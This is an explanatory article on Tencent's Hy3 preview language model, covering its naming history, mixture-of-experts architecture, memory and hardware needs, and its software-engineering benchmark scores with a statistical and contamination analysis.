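# Hy3 preview: Tencent's 295-billion-parameter language model of April 2026

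## What Hy3 preview is and who made it

Hy3 preview is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, from the Chinese internet company Tencent. Tencent released it on 23 April 2026 and let anyone download it. It has 295 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 21 billion of them for each word or word fragment it processes. On tests of software engineering and web search, it scored far above Hy2, Tencent's previous flagship, but below Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic. Tencent has since superseded it with a finished version, Hy3, released on 6 July 2026, and then with a much larger generation, Hy4.

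The better release date for the model itself is 23 April 2026, although the English announcement from Tencent (2026) is dated 24 April. Tencent dates the model files to 23 April on its page at Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and in July Tencent (2026) also gave 23 April as the launch date.

Tencent developed Hy3 preview itself, and the team behind it signs as the Tencent Hy Team. The model is easy to confuse with those of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. DeepSeek (2026) released previews of its V4 models on 24 April, one of them almost the same size at 284 billion parameters. In late May, a DeepSeek model and Hy3 preview held the top two places in the same usage ranking.

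Tencent is best known for the messaging app WeChat and for video games, and its existing products shape much of what it wants from a language model. At launch, it put Hy3 preview into its chatbot Yuanbao, its programming assistant CodeBuddy, its office assistant WorkBuddy, Tencent Docs and several other products. Outside developers could download the model or pay to use it through Tencent's cloud service.

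### Hunyuan, Hy and the numbers

Hunyuan (混元) is the older name of Tencent's model family, and Hy is the short form the company now prefers. Both are still in use, especially in Chinese, where the press writes "混元Hy4". The number is the generation, and "preview" means an early release of a generation that Tencent intends to keep training.

The names are easy to confuse. Hy2, HY 2.0 and Hunyuan 2.0 are all the same model. "Hy3" is more confusing because it can refer to two different models. Tencent gave that name to the July version, but people had been using it for the preview since the spring. A comment about "Hy3" from May 2026 is therefore about the preview, which had less training than the model now called Hy3.

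Tencent released Hy2 on 5 December 2025. In a post that day, which Dataconomy's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters* (2025) reproduces, the company said the model had 406 billion parameters, with 32 billion active at a time. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0, its next-generation AI model* (2025) gives the same figures and adds that Hy2 came in two versions: Think, for problems that need working out, and Instruct.

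Hy3 preview is smaller than Hy2, with about 27% fewer total parameters and about a third fewer active ones, so its improvement over Hy2 did not come from size. Both models can take in the same length of text.

### Yao Shunyu and the reorganisation

Tencent changed who led its model development between Hy2 and Hy3 preview. On 17 December 2025, twelve days after releasing Hy2, it announced that Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, would be its chief AI scientist. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), Yao sits in the chief executive's office as chief scientist and reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. Yao also heads the AI infrastructure and large language model departments, and in that job reports to Lu Shan, who runs the company's engineering group. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) lists three units that Tencent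 created in the same overhaul, for AI infrastructure, AI data and the data computing platform.

Yao's earlier research gives some idea of the expertise Tencent was hiring. In 2022 Yao proposed ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning in writing and taking an action, such as running a search, and then reads the result. Yao also worked on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. It is one of the tests on which Tencent reports results for Hy3 preview. Tencent says the new model improved most in coding and tool use, which is consistent with Yao's appointment but doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to Yao.

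After taking the job, Yao had the company's training systems rebuilt from scratch. Tencent dates this work to February 2026 in one announcement and to late January in another. The Korean news article *텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개…코딩·에이전트 성능 강화* (김, 2026) reports that Yao also set development rules against lopsided abilities, training merely to raise test scores, and excessive use of computing power.

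Whichever date is correct, the first model from the new systems came out within about three months, which partly explains the word "preview". Yao said in the April announcement that the early release would let Tencent collect feedback before the official launch. 김 writes that reviewers at the time thought the design was complete but found the actual performance a little disappointing.

### The basic terms

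Before a language model processes text, software splits it into **tokens** from a fixed list. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hy3 preview's list has 120,832 entries. The model produces all its output one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token on the list, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Hy3 preview has a **context window** of 256K, or roughly 256,000 tokens, which is the most text it can take into account at once. The user's question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and whatever the model has written so far all count towards this limit. At the usual estimate of three quarters of an English word per token, the window holds about 190,000 words, the length of a long novel.

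**Parameters**, also called weights, are the numbers the model uses to turn a string of tokens into those probabilities. Their count can be checked against the size of the download. Tencent stores each parameter in two bytes (16 bits), so the 295 billion parameters and another 3.8 billion in an add-on layer take up just under 598 gigabytes. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, gives 598 gigabytes as the size of the July Hy3, which has the same architecture. Hy3 preview is a **mixture of experts**, a network that contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. As a result, only 21 billion parameters, about 7% of the total, are active at a time. The other 93% must still be in memory, and Tencent's instructions for running the model assume a server with eight large graphics processors.

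A model has **open weights** if anyone may download its parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same words and adds that users can then employ and modify the model in unrestricted ways. That seems technically true of Hy3 preview, since Tencent can't see or stop what people do with the files on their own machines, but Tencent's own restrictive licence limits what they are allowed to do. Tencent calls the release "open source". "Open weights" is more exact, because Tencent offers the finished parameters and code to run and adapt them, but not the text it trained them on.

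Training has two main stages. In **pretraining**, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a **base model**, which has learned a lot about language and the world but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, as if continuing an exam paper. Tencent also published the base model, as Hy3 preview-Base.

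**Post-training** is everything done afterwards to make the base model useful. It includes training on examples of good answers and **reinforcement learning**, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of attempt that scored well more likely. Reinforcement learning works best where scoring is quick and easy and the result is hard to dispute, such as checking whether a repaired program passes its tests or whether a sum is correct. The distinction between the two stages matters especially for the Hy3 generation because Tencent attributes the July version's improvement to better post-training data and more reinforcement learning, with the size and design of the network unchanged.

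An **agent** is a model that works in a loop with little or no human supervision. It makes a plan, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. Tencent reports that Hy3 preview has carried out workflows of up to 495 steps for real users. A model that made an unrecoverable error in just one step out of a hundred would rarely finish a workflow that long.

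The model only produces text, so it can't do any of this alone. The **scaffold** is the ordinary program around it that supplies instructions, carries out tool calls, feeds back the results and keeps track of what has happened so far. CodeBuddy is one scaffold, and Cline and KiloCode are others from outside Tencent.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An agent's score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Tencent ran the July Hy3 in several scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench tasks, and reports that accuracy varied by no more than 4%. Tencent presents this as a sign of reliability, and it probably is. With that much variation, though, a lead of two or three points between models run in different scaffolds may be little evidence that one model is better. Some of the other benchmarks Tencent cites for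 Hy3 preview are internal, so outsiders can't easily repeat them.

### Three settings for reasoning

Many recent models can write out their working before they answer, trying an approach, checking it and starting over if it fails. This tends to help on hard problems, but it is slow because the model has to generate the working token by token.

Hy2 came in two versions to handle the trade-off. Hy3 preview has a single set of weights and a reasoning setting that the developer chooses with each request. With "no_think", the model answers immediately. With "high", it reasons at length first, and with "low" it reasons less. Tencent recommends "high" for mathematics, programming and other complex tasks.

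The default is "no_think". Tencent's cloud service has a simpler on-off control for thinking, and its documentation page *深度思考* ("deep thinking") lists it as off by default for Hy3 preview. Thinking is always on in the Think version of Hy2, and it is on by default for DeepSeek's V4 models, which Tencent also hosts. So a developer who switches from one of those models to Hy3 preview and changes nothing else gets the new model at its quickest and, on hard problems, probably at its weakest. Any comparison of scores needs to state the setting. Tencent seems to have reconsidered the default later, since Willison found in the files of Hy4 preview that a request with no setting runs at "high".

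### What came after

Hy3 preview was Tencent's newest flagship for 74 days. According to Caixin's *腾讯发布新模型混元Hy4 首次引入视觉理解能力* (2026), Tencent has released a major version about every two months since rebuilding its training systems, each time starting with a preview and following it with an improved final version. The Hy4 generation has more than two and a half times as many parameters as Hy3, and Tencent told Caixin that Hy5 will be even larger. The Hy team also conceded that Hy4 remains well behind the best closed models, whose weights are not public.

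- **23 April 2026: Hy3 preview.** 295 billion parameters, 21 billion active, a context window of 256,000 tokens.
- **6 July 2026: Hy3.** The same size and architecture, with more post-training, after Tencent had gathered feedback from over 50 products. Tencent also moved to a standard permissive licence.
- **28 August 2026: Hy4 preview.** Tencent (2026) gives 770 billion parameters, 49 billion active, and a context window of more than a million tokens.
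- **4 November 2026: Hy4.** Tencent (2026) launched the finished version with a promise to publish the weights within days. It is the first Hy model that can interpret images and, as Tencent describes it, the first that can operate a computer through its graphical interface as well as by typed commands. The weights followed on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), shortly after those of a smaller model, Hy4 flash.

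## How the model works: 192 experts, eight used per token

Hy3 preview is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers, revises that list in 80 successive layers and uses the result to predict the next token. Tencent published the network's main dimensions with the weights, so anyone can trace how the model processes a token and check its advertised size.

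### One token's path

The first component is a table with 120,832 rows, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. Each row is a vector (an ordered list) of 4,096 numbers learned in training. If the text so far ends in "bank", the software looks up that token's row and passes the vector to the first layer. At this point the vector is the same whether the text is about rivers or loans.

Each layer then uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network to process the token's vector separately from the others. Both steps compute an adjustment and add it to the vector, so the last layer's output is the original row plus 160 adjustments.

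A second table of the same size converts this final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some models save memory by using one table for both jobs, but Hy3 preview uses two, according to the settings listed by vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the software uses these to draw the next token.

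The experts are in the feed-forward part of each layer except the first, which has a single "dense" network that runs in full for every token. Each of the other 79 layers has 192 small networks, the experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. The whole model has 15,168 experts, and each token goes through 632 of them.

Designers often keep the first layer dense because the vector has picked up very little context by then, so a router would have little information for choosing experts. That is probably Tencent's reason too. The dense network is nearly as wide as the nine experts that run in each later layer combined. Tencent's specifications and training script both give its width as 13,312 numbers. NVIDIA's *Hy3-preview*, a guide to adapting the model, gives 1,536, which is the width of one expert.

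### Attention, and the memory it needs

Attention is how the vector for "bank" comes to reflect an earlier "river". Each layer has 64 attention heads working side by side. A head computes a query for the current token, which is a vector of 128 numbers, and compares it with a key of the same length for every token so far. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. The head then converts these products into weights:

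weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ / √128) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √128)

Each token also has a value, which is another 128 numbers, and the head uses these weights to output a weighted average of the values. The layer joins the outputs of its 64 heads into a vector of 8,192 numbers, then multiplies this vector by a matrix to get the 4,096 numbers of the adjustment.

Before comparing queries with keys, the model rescales each one to a standard size. Hugging Face's *Hy3-preview* (2026) describes this as a way to make training more stable. The model also rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that their dot product reflects how far apart the two tokens are. Hy3 preview's slowest rotations turn only a tiny amount per token, which helps it distinguish positions across a very long text.

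The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. This store, called the KV cache, can become very large. In the original transformer design, each of the 64 heads would have its own keys and values. Hy3 preview uses **grouped-query attention**, in which eight query heads share each set of keys and values, so the model computes only eight sets for its 64 queries.

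The memory per token is easy to work out. In each layer the software stores a key and a value for eight heads, with 128 numbers in each and two bytes per number:

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes, or 4 KiB

Storing the keys and values takes 320 KiB per token across 80 layers, so a full context window of 262,144 tokens takes 80 GiB (about 86 gigabytes). Without grouping, the same window would take 640 GiB, more than the model's weights. However, heads in the same group share keys and values, which gives them less freedom to specialise.

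Hugging Face lists a default maximum of 131,072 tokens, half the context window Tencent advertises. That default seems to be a leftover in the library's code. *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, tiny-random's miniature of the model for debugging, copies Tencent's configuration file except for a few settings that shrink the network, and its maximum is 262,144 tokens.

Grouping saves memory but not arithmetic, because each of the 64 query heads still compares the new token with all the earlier ones. These comparisons take about 2.6 million operations per earlier token, while the 21 billion active parameters take about 42 billion operations per new token regardless of length. The two are equal at around 16,000 tokens. With a full window, the comparisons take roughly sixteen times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, so the small number of active parameters is a poor guide to how much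 computation very long inputs require.

### How the router picks eight experts

After attention, the vector reaches the router. Call the vector x. For each expert i the router has a vector wᵢ, also 4,096 numbers long, and computes a score between 0 and 1:

sᵢ = σ(wᵢ·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, so each expert's score depends only on its own wᵢ and the token. Many earlier mixture-of-experts models used softmax instead, which lowers the other scores when one expert's score rises.

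The router then adds a stored correction bᵢ, the bias, and picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. Call this set T. In the standard form of this kind of router, the bias counts only towards the choice. The weights of the chosen experts come from the uncorrected scores:

gᵢ = 2.826 × sᵢ / Σⱼ∈T sⱼ

The feed-forward part of the layer outputs the weighted sum of the eight, plus the output of one **shared expert** that runs for every token:

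y = E_shared(x) + Σᵢ∈T gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

*Hy3 MoE experts*, by aymous, describes the July version, which has the same architecture. It lists the steps in the same order: score the experts, pick eight, divide their scores by the sum, and multiply by 2.826.

Suppose one of the chosen experts scores 0.9 and the other seven score 0.5 each, for a sum of 4.4. The first expert gets a weight of 0.58 and each of the others gets 0.32, so even an expert that scores well above the others supplies only about a fifth of the total weight.

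The factor 2.826 is very close to the square root of 8, which suggests that it corrects for averaging the outputs of eight experts. If eight vectors of similar length point in unrelated directions, their average is about 1/√8 as long as one of them. Multiplying by √8 restores the length, so the eight routed experts together have about as much effect as one expert at full strength.

Every expert, shared or routed, has the same internal structure, with three matrices:

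E(x) = D(SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

G and U each reduce the 4,096 numbers to 1,536. SiLU, the function z × σ(z), lets the network compute more than straight-line relationships. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number, and D expands the result back to 4,096.

Training determines what each expert does; nobody assigns them subjects such as chemistry or French. For each token, the router makes a new choice of eight experts at every layer, from about 40 trillion possible sets. The shared expert is meant to handle processing useful for nearly every token, so that the 192 others needn't each learn it separately.

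### What the bias is for

Without correction, routers like this tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Early in training, some experts score slightly higher by chance. They receive more tokens and so improve more, and training then raises their scores further. The rest get few tokens and hardly improve. In the extreme case, each layer would send every token to the same eight experts, and about 274 billion of the model's 295 billion parameters would go unused.

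An uneven load also slows the model down. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, each expert gets about 171 on average. NVIDIA's recipe for adapting the model divides the experts in each layer among 32 graphics processors (GPUs), six to each. The next layer can't start until all of them have finished, so one GPU with two or three heavily used experts holds up the other 31.

The older remedy adds a penalty for uneven loads to the quantity that training tries to minimise. This works, but the model then learns to spread tokens evenly as well as to predict text, and the two aims can conflict. The bias avoids much of this conflict. In the usual method, the training program checks the load after each batch, lowers bᵢ slightly for experts that got too many tokens and raises it for those that got too few.

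Suppose two experts are candidates for the eighth place, with scores of 0.62 and 0.60. If the first has been overloaded and has a bias of −0.03, its adjusted score is 0.59, so the router picks the second, whose bias is zero. The second expert's weight still comes from its unadjusted score. The bias changes the choice only because the two scores were nearly tied, and an expert with a large lead would still be chosen.

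Tencent's exact update rule may differ from this, but the published code is consistent with it. Hugging Face says its version of the model computes no balancing penalty, and NVIDIA describes the bias as tracking each expert's load. NVIDIA's recipe freezes the biases during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. That seems sensible, since a narrow set of examples might well need some experts more than others.

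### Adding up to 295 billion

Tencent's main table of specifications omits the width of each expert, but its published fine-tuning script sets it to 1,536. Each expert has three 4,096 × 1,536 matrices, which together contain 18.9 million parameters.

| Part | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 192 × 79 × 3 × 4,096 × 1,536 | 286.29 | 11.93 |
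| Attention | 80 × 4,096 × 128 × (64 + 8 + 8 + 64) | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| Shared experts | 79 × 3 × 4,096 × 1,536 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Input and output tables | 2 × 120,832 × 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dense network in the first layer | 3 × 4,096 × 13,312 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Routers | 79 × 192 × 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Sum** | | **295.0** | **20.7** |

The four numbers in the attention brackets are for the query, key and value heads and the matrix that combines the outputs. The active count uses the same calculation with eight experts instead of 192. The result is 20.7 billion, which rounds to Tencent's figure of 21 billion. It is slightly too high because it includes the whole input table, though each token needs only one row.

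The routed experts hold 97% of the model's parameters but only 58% of those active for each token. Attention holds 2% of the total and 29% of the active parameters. If Tencent doubled the number of experts and still used eight at a time, the model would grow to about 581 billion parameters and the active count would barely change. The design therefore lets the network store much more without doing much more arithmetic for each token, but it also makes the total parameter count a poor guide to how much computation goes into an answer.

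### Guessing one token ahead

A language model normally has to finish one token before starting the next. With a single user, this wastes much of the GPU's capacity, because the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory rather than calculating with them. So checking two tokens in one pass takes only slightly longer than producing one. Hy3 preview takes advantage of this with an extra **multi-token-prediction** (MTP) layer, which guesses the token after next.

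In the structure that tiny-random prints, the layer joins two vectors of 4,096 numbers and reduces the result to 4,096. In the usual design, one is the main model's final vector and the other is the table row for the token just chosen. The combined vector goes through a complete mixture-of-experts layer with its own attention, 192 routed experts and shared expert. Together these parts have 3.75 billion parameters, which matches Tencent's figure of 3.8 billion. Nearly all the parameters are in the experts, and only eight of the 192 run for each guess.

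Suppose the model has just produced "New" and the MTP layer drafts "York" as the next token. The main model processes both tokens in a single pass. Its output at "New" gives its own probabilities for the next token, which the software uses to accept or reject the draft. If the software accepts "York", the output at "York" supplies the token after it, so the pass produces two tokens. If the software rejects "York", it discards everything computed from that token and uses the output at "New" to choose a replacement, so the pass produces one token, as it would have without a draft.

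When the software always takes the most likely token, it accepts a draft only if the main model would have chosen the same one. When it draws at random, as Tencent recommends, the standard rule is slightly more complicated. Let p be the main model's probability for the drafted token and q the probability the MTP layer gave it. The software accepts the draft with probability

min(1, p/q)

After rejecting a guess, the main model draws a replacement from the tokens it gave a higher probability than the MTP layer did, in proportion to the difference. With this rule, the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had worked alone, so a bad guess wastes some time but doesn't make the text worse.

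Tencent's instructions set the number of drafted tokens to one, so each pass produces 1 + a tokens on average, where a is the share of drafts the software accepts. At an acceptance rate of 80%, that is 1.8 tokens. The real gain in speed is smaller, because drafting takes time and the two tokens may need different experts, up to 16 in each layer. vLLM's *Hy3-preview Usage Guide* recommends switching MTP on for faster responses but gives no acceptance rate, so the speedup in practice is unclear.

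### Why it still needs eight large GPUs

Using eight experts out of 192 cuts the arithmetic for each token by a factor of about 14, at least for short texts. It doesn't reduce the memory the model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts and the router chooses them only when the token reaches the layer. In principle, the software could keep the experts in the server's ordinary memory and fetch eight for each layer, but a token's routed experts take up 24 gigabytes over the 79 layers. Fetching them at 60 gigabytes a second, a good speed for the link to a GPU, would take 0.4 seconds per token.

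So all 598 gigabytes of weights have to be in GPU memory for the model to run at a useful speed.

A common server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The weights would fit and leave 42 gigabytes free, but the KV cache needs twice that for one full context window, and the software needs working space as well. The vLLM project considers such a server too small and advises spreading the model over several. Tencent recommends eight of NVIDIA's H20-3e GPUs, which have 141 gigabytes each, or something larger. With eight H20-3e GPUs, about 530 gigabytes remain after the weights are loaded, enough for six conversations that fill the context window or many short ones.

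Sparsity also saves less reading of the weights when the model serves several users at once, because different tokens need different experts. If 32 users each generate a token at the same time and the router spreads the tokens evenly and independently, the GPUs must read about three quarters of the experts in every layer. In vLLM's example test, eight H20-3e GPUs handled up to 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, and produced a total of 584 tokens a second. Each user would typically have waited about three seconds for the first token, then received roughly 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

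Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the memory the weights need. *tencent/Hy3* (Willison, 2026) gives a size of 300 gigabytes for the 8-bit edition of the July version, which would fit on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs with plenty of room. vLLM's *Hy3 Usage Guide* says the July version runs on the same model code as the preview, so the saving should be about the same for both. But Tencent listed only 16-bit weights for the preview and pointed developers to its compression toolkit, AngelSlim, for anything smaller.

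Adapting the model takes far more hardware than running it. Full training typically needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 4.7 terabytes for Hy3 preview, because the program also stores a correction for every parameter and a record of past corrections. NVIDIA's recipe for full training uses 128 GPUs. Tencent's script can run on as few as eight, in a single server, but it moves part of the data out of GPU memory, which is slower.

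### Tencent's argument for the size

Tencent presents 295 billion parameters as a good balance between ability and cost. In its announcement, it claims "optimal intelligence density at comparable cost" and a 40% improvement in inference efficiency (how efficiently the finished model runs). It credits the gain to designing the network together with the software that runs it, and to better computing performance and compression.

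This is weak evidence for the choice of size. To show that 295 billion is best, Tencent would need to train models of several sizes in the same way and compare their ability and running costs, and the announcement includes no such comparison. It also doesn't define "intelligence density" or give a baseline for the 40%. If the baseline is Hy2, the smaller number of active parameters could account for the whole 40%, because a third less arithmetic per token allows about 50% more tokens for the same computing power. That would support using fewer active parameters, but it wouldn't show that 295 billion is the best total. Tencent's base model scores close to some much larger models, which is more relevant, but those models are older and were trained on different data.

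Hy3 preview went against a trend towards models with trillions of parameters, according to OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm*. Hardware may partly explain the choice of size. At 16 bits per parameter, a model twice as large wouldn't fit on one server of eight 141-gigabyte GPUs, while Hy3 preview fits and leaves nearly half the memory for users' conversations.

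Tencent's next generation came soon after and was far larger, though Tencent's *Hy4 preview* describes the same basic layout, with one dense layer followed by 77 layers with experts. Willison puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, too much for the server Tencent had recommended in April. The argument for 295 billion parameters is therefore better read as a judgement about what was practical in spring 2026 than as a finding about how large a model should be.

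## Software engineering: the gain over Hy2 and the gap to Claude

Hy3 preview scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, compared with 53.0% for Hy2 and 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Hy3 preview scored 54.4%, up from Hy2's 23.2%. These are large gains for models released less than five months apart, but their significance depends on the tasks and the scoring.

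### How a SWE-bench Verified task works

Every task starts from a fault that programmers have already fixed on GitHub, a website where developers keep code, report problems ("issues") and propose changes ("pull requests"). The original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), contains 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects, each with the pull request that fixed it. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

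Some of those tasks were unclear or unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three judging each one. A serious objection from any of the three excluded the task. This removed 68% of the screened tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

The test then runs as follows:

1. The testing software restores the project to its state just before the fix.
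2. The model receives this copy of the code and the text of the issue. It doesn't see the real fix or the tests.
3. Working through a scaffold, the model searches the files, runs commands and edits the code. The edits form its patch.
4. The testing software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. Tests in one set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the fault has gone. Those in the other set passed both before and after, so they check that nothing else has broken.
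5. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

OpenAI gives one task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as a good example. SymPy's function kernS turns typed text into a formula. The issue reports that kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" and includes code that reproduces the crash. According to the error message, the function used a variable called kern before giving it a value.

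A model would typically run those lines to see the crash, then search for kernS and read the function. The issue quotes the failing line, which checks whether kern occurs in the text. Some inputs must therefore reach that line before kern has been set. The model has to find the code path that allows this, then either set the variable or skip the check. After editing the file, it would run the lines again and perhaps try a few other formulas.

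The hidden test calls kernS on the same text and requires the result to equal 2x/(x − 1). A patch that stopped the crash but returned the wrong formula would fail. A patch would also fail if it broke other parts of SymPy that the existing tests cover.

Most of the tasks are about this small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners expected 39% to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, another 52% to take less than an hour, and only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score therefore shows that a model can fix small, clearly described faults in well-known Python code, but is much weaker evidence that it can design a new program or work in a company's private code.

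### How Terminal-Bench 2.0 works

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution (Pi, Lam and colleagues, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The container is an isolated environment that behaves like a small Linux computer and comes with the files and programs the task needs.

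The model gets the instruction and access to the container's command line. In Terminus 2, the simple scaffold supplied with the benchmark, it receives the terminal screen's contents and replies with an analysis, a plan and the keystrokes to send. The scaffold sends them and returns the new screen. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or runs out of time. A script then checks the result, regardless of the method used to produce it. For example, it may check whether a program runs or a file contains the right numbers.

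*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) divides the 89 tasks into 16 categories, including security, data science and games. Steel.dev's examples include closing a security hole and debugging asynchronous code, in which several operations overlap in time.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 dates from November 2025. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) says the first version was replaced because models were improving and some of the old tasks were unreliable. One task involved downloading a video from YouTube, whose bot defences changed so often that a working solution could fail the next day.

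### The scores and where they come from

| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 80.8 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 77.8 | |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 76.8 | |
| Hy3 preview | Tencent | 74.4 | 54.4 |
| Hy2 | Tencent | 53.0 | 23.2 |

All the comparison figures except Claude's Terminal-Bench score trace back to charts that Tencent published at launch. The only scores Tencent gives in text are Hy3 preview's own two, on the model's download page. Its English announcement claims a large improvement in coding but gives no scores. One press report placed Hy3 preview above GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, the two other Chinese models, on SWE-bench Verified, but the report's own figures show it below both.

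Tencent probably took Claude's 80.8% from Anthropic instead of testing the model itself. The score matches the 80.84% that Anhaia's *Claude Opus 4.6 Hit 80.84% on SWE-bench. What That Hides* attributes to Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI measured 79% in its own test. Claude's Terminal-Bench score comes from ITPro's *Anthropic reveals Claude Opus 4.6*, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes that score as the highest of any model at the time.

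Hy2's 53.0% has no such outside check, and the size of the gain depends on it as much as on the new score.

### What the gain amounts to

Hy2 solved 265 of the 500 tasks (53.0%), and Hy3 preview solved 372 (74.4%). That is a gain of 21.4 percentage points, or 40% relative to Hy2's score. Failures fell by 46%, from 235 to 128. The failure rate, which fell from nearly one in two to about one in four, is probably the most useful of these numbers for someone deciding whether to give the model a small bug to fix.

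The comparison with Claude also depends on the measure. Hy3 preview closed about three quarters of the gap between Hy2 and Claude, and its score is 8% lower than Claude's in relative terms. But it failed 128 tasks, a third more than Claude's 96.

The Terminal-Bench score more than doubled, a much larger relative increase than the 40% gain. Measured by the reduction in failures, though, the Terminal-Bench improvement is slightly the smaller of the two. Its failure rate fell 41%, from 76.8% to 45.6%.

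Some of any difference could be luck in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. If p is the share solved and n the number of tasks, the standard error of a score is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.744 × 0.256 / 500) ≈ 0.0195

or about 2 percentage points. With another 500 tasks of the same kind, Hy3 preview's score would typically differ by about that much, and it would only rarely differ by more than 4.

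Comparing two models involves two such errors. If they are independent, the error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Comparison with Hy3 preview | Gap (points) | Error of the gap (points) | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy2 | 21.4 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| GLM-5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The gain over Hy2 is too large to plausibly be due to chance in which tasks were chosen. Claude's lead is probably real too, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 12 points. GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 lead by so little that the differences could easily be due to chance.

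This calculation somewhat overstates the error, because the models attempted the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. The gap between two models depends only on the tasks that one solved and the other failed. Suppose Claude solved 56 tasks that Hy3 preview failed, and Hy3 preview solved 24 that Claude failed. The error would then be about √80 / 500, or 1.8 points, and Claude's lead would be over three times as large. With the same number of split results, GLM-5's lead would be borderline. The total scores don't show how many split results there were.

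Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so its standard errors are much larger, about 5 points for Hy3 preview's score. Running each task several times reduces the randomness from a model's attempts, but not the error from having so few tasks. The 31-point gain over Hy2 is still several times its standard error. The 11-point gap to Claude is only about one and a half times its standard error, if the errors in the two scores are independent. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, an analysis of the public results, finds that 24 of 25 pairs of agents with neighbouring ranks are too close to separate.

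### Leaked solutions

SWE-bench Verified itself adds uncertainty beyond sampling error. In February 2026, two months before Tencent released Hy3 preview, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models have seen the solutions, and many tests are faulty.

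The issues and their fixes are public, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They have therefore had many chances to enter models' pretraining data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI checked for this by using GPT-5 to question models from three companies about each task, over as many as 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to an astronomy library and quoted the programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django fix when given only the task's ID.

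OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called edit_only, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from information about a later version of Django.

But a model that has memorized some fixes may still earn most of its score without them. Contamination also matters less in a comparison of two models from one company. The tasks were already public when Tencent trained Hy2, so contamination should have raised both scores, and it would inflate the gain only to the extent that Hy3 preview memorized more.

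Hy3 preview may well have memorized more than Hy2, and outsiders can't check how much GitHub material Tencent added when it rebuilt its training systems. But to explain the whole gain, memorization would have to account for 107 extra tasks, more than three times the 31 suspicious solutions from GPT-5.2. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.2 is a different model and memorization can also help with ordinary tasks, but it suggests that contamination explains a minor part of the gain.

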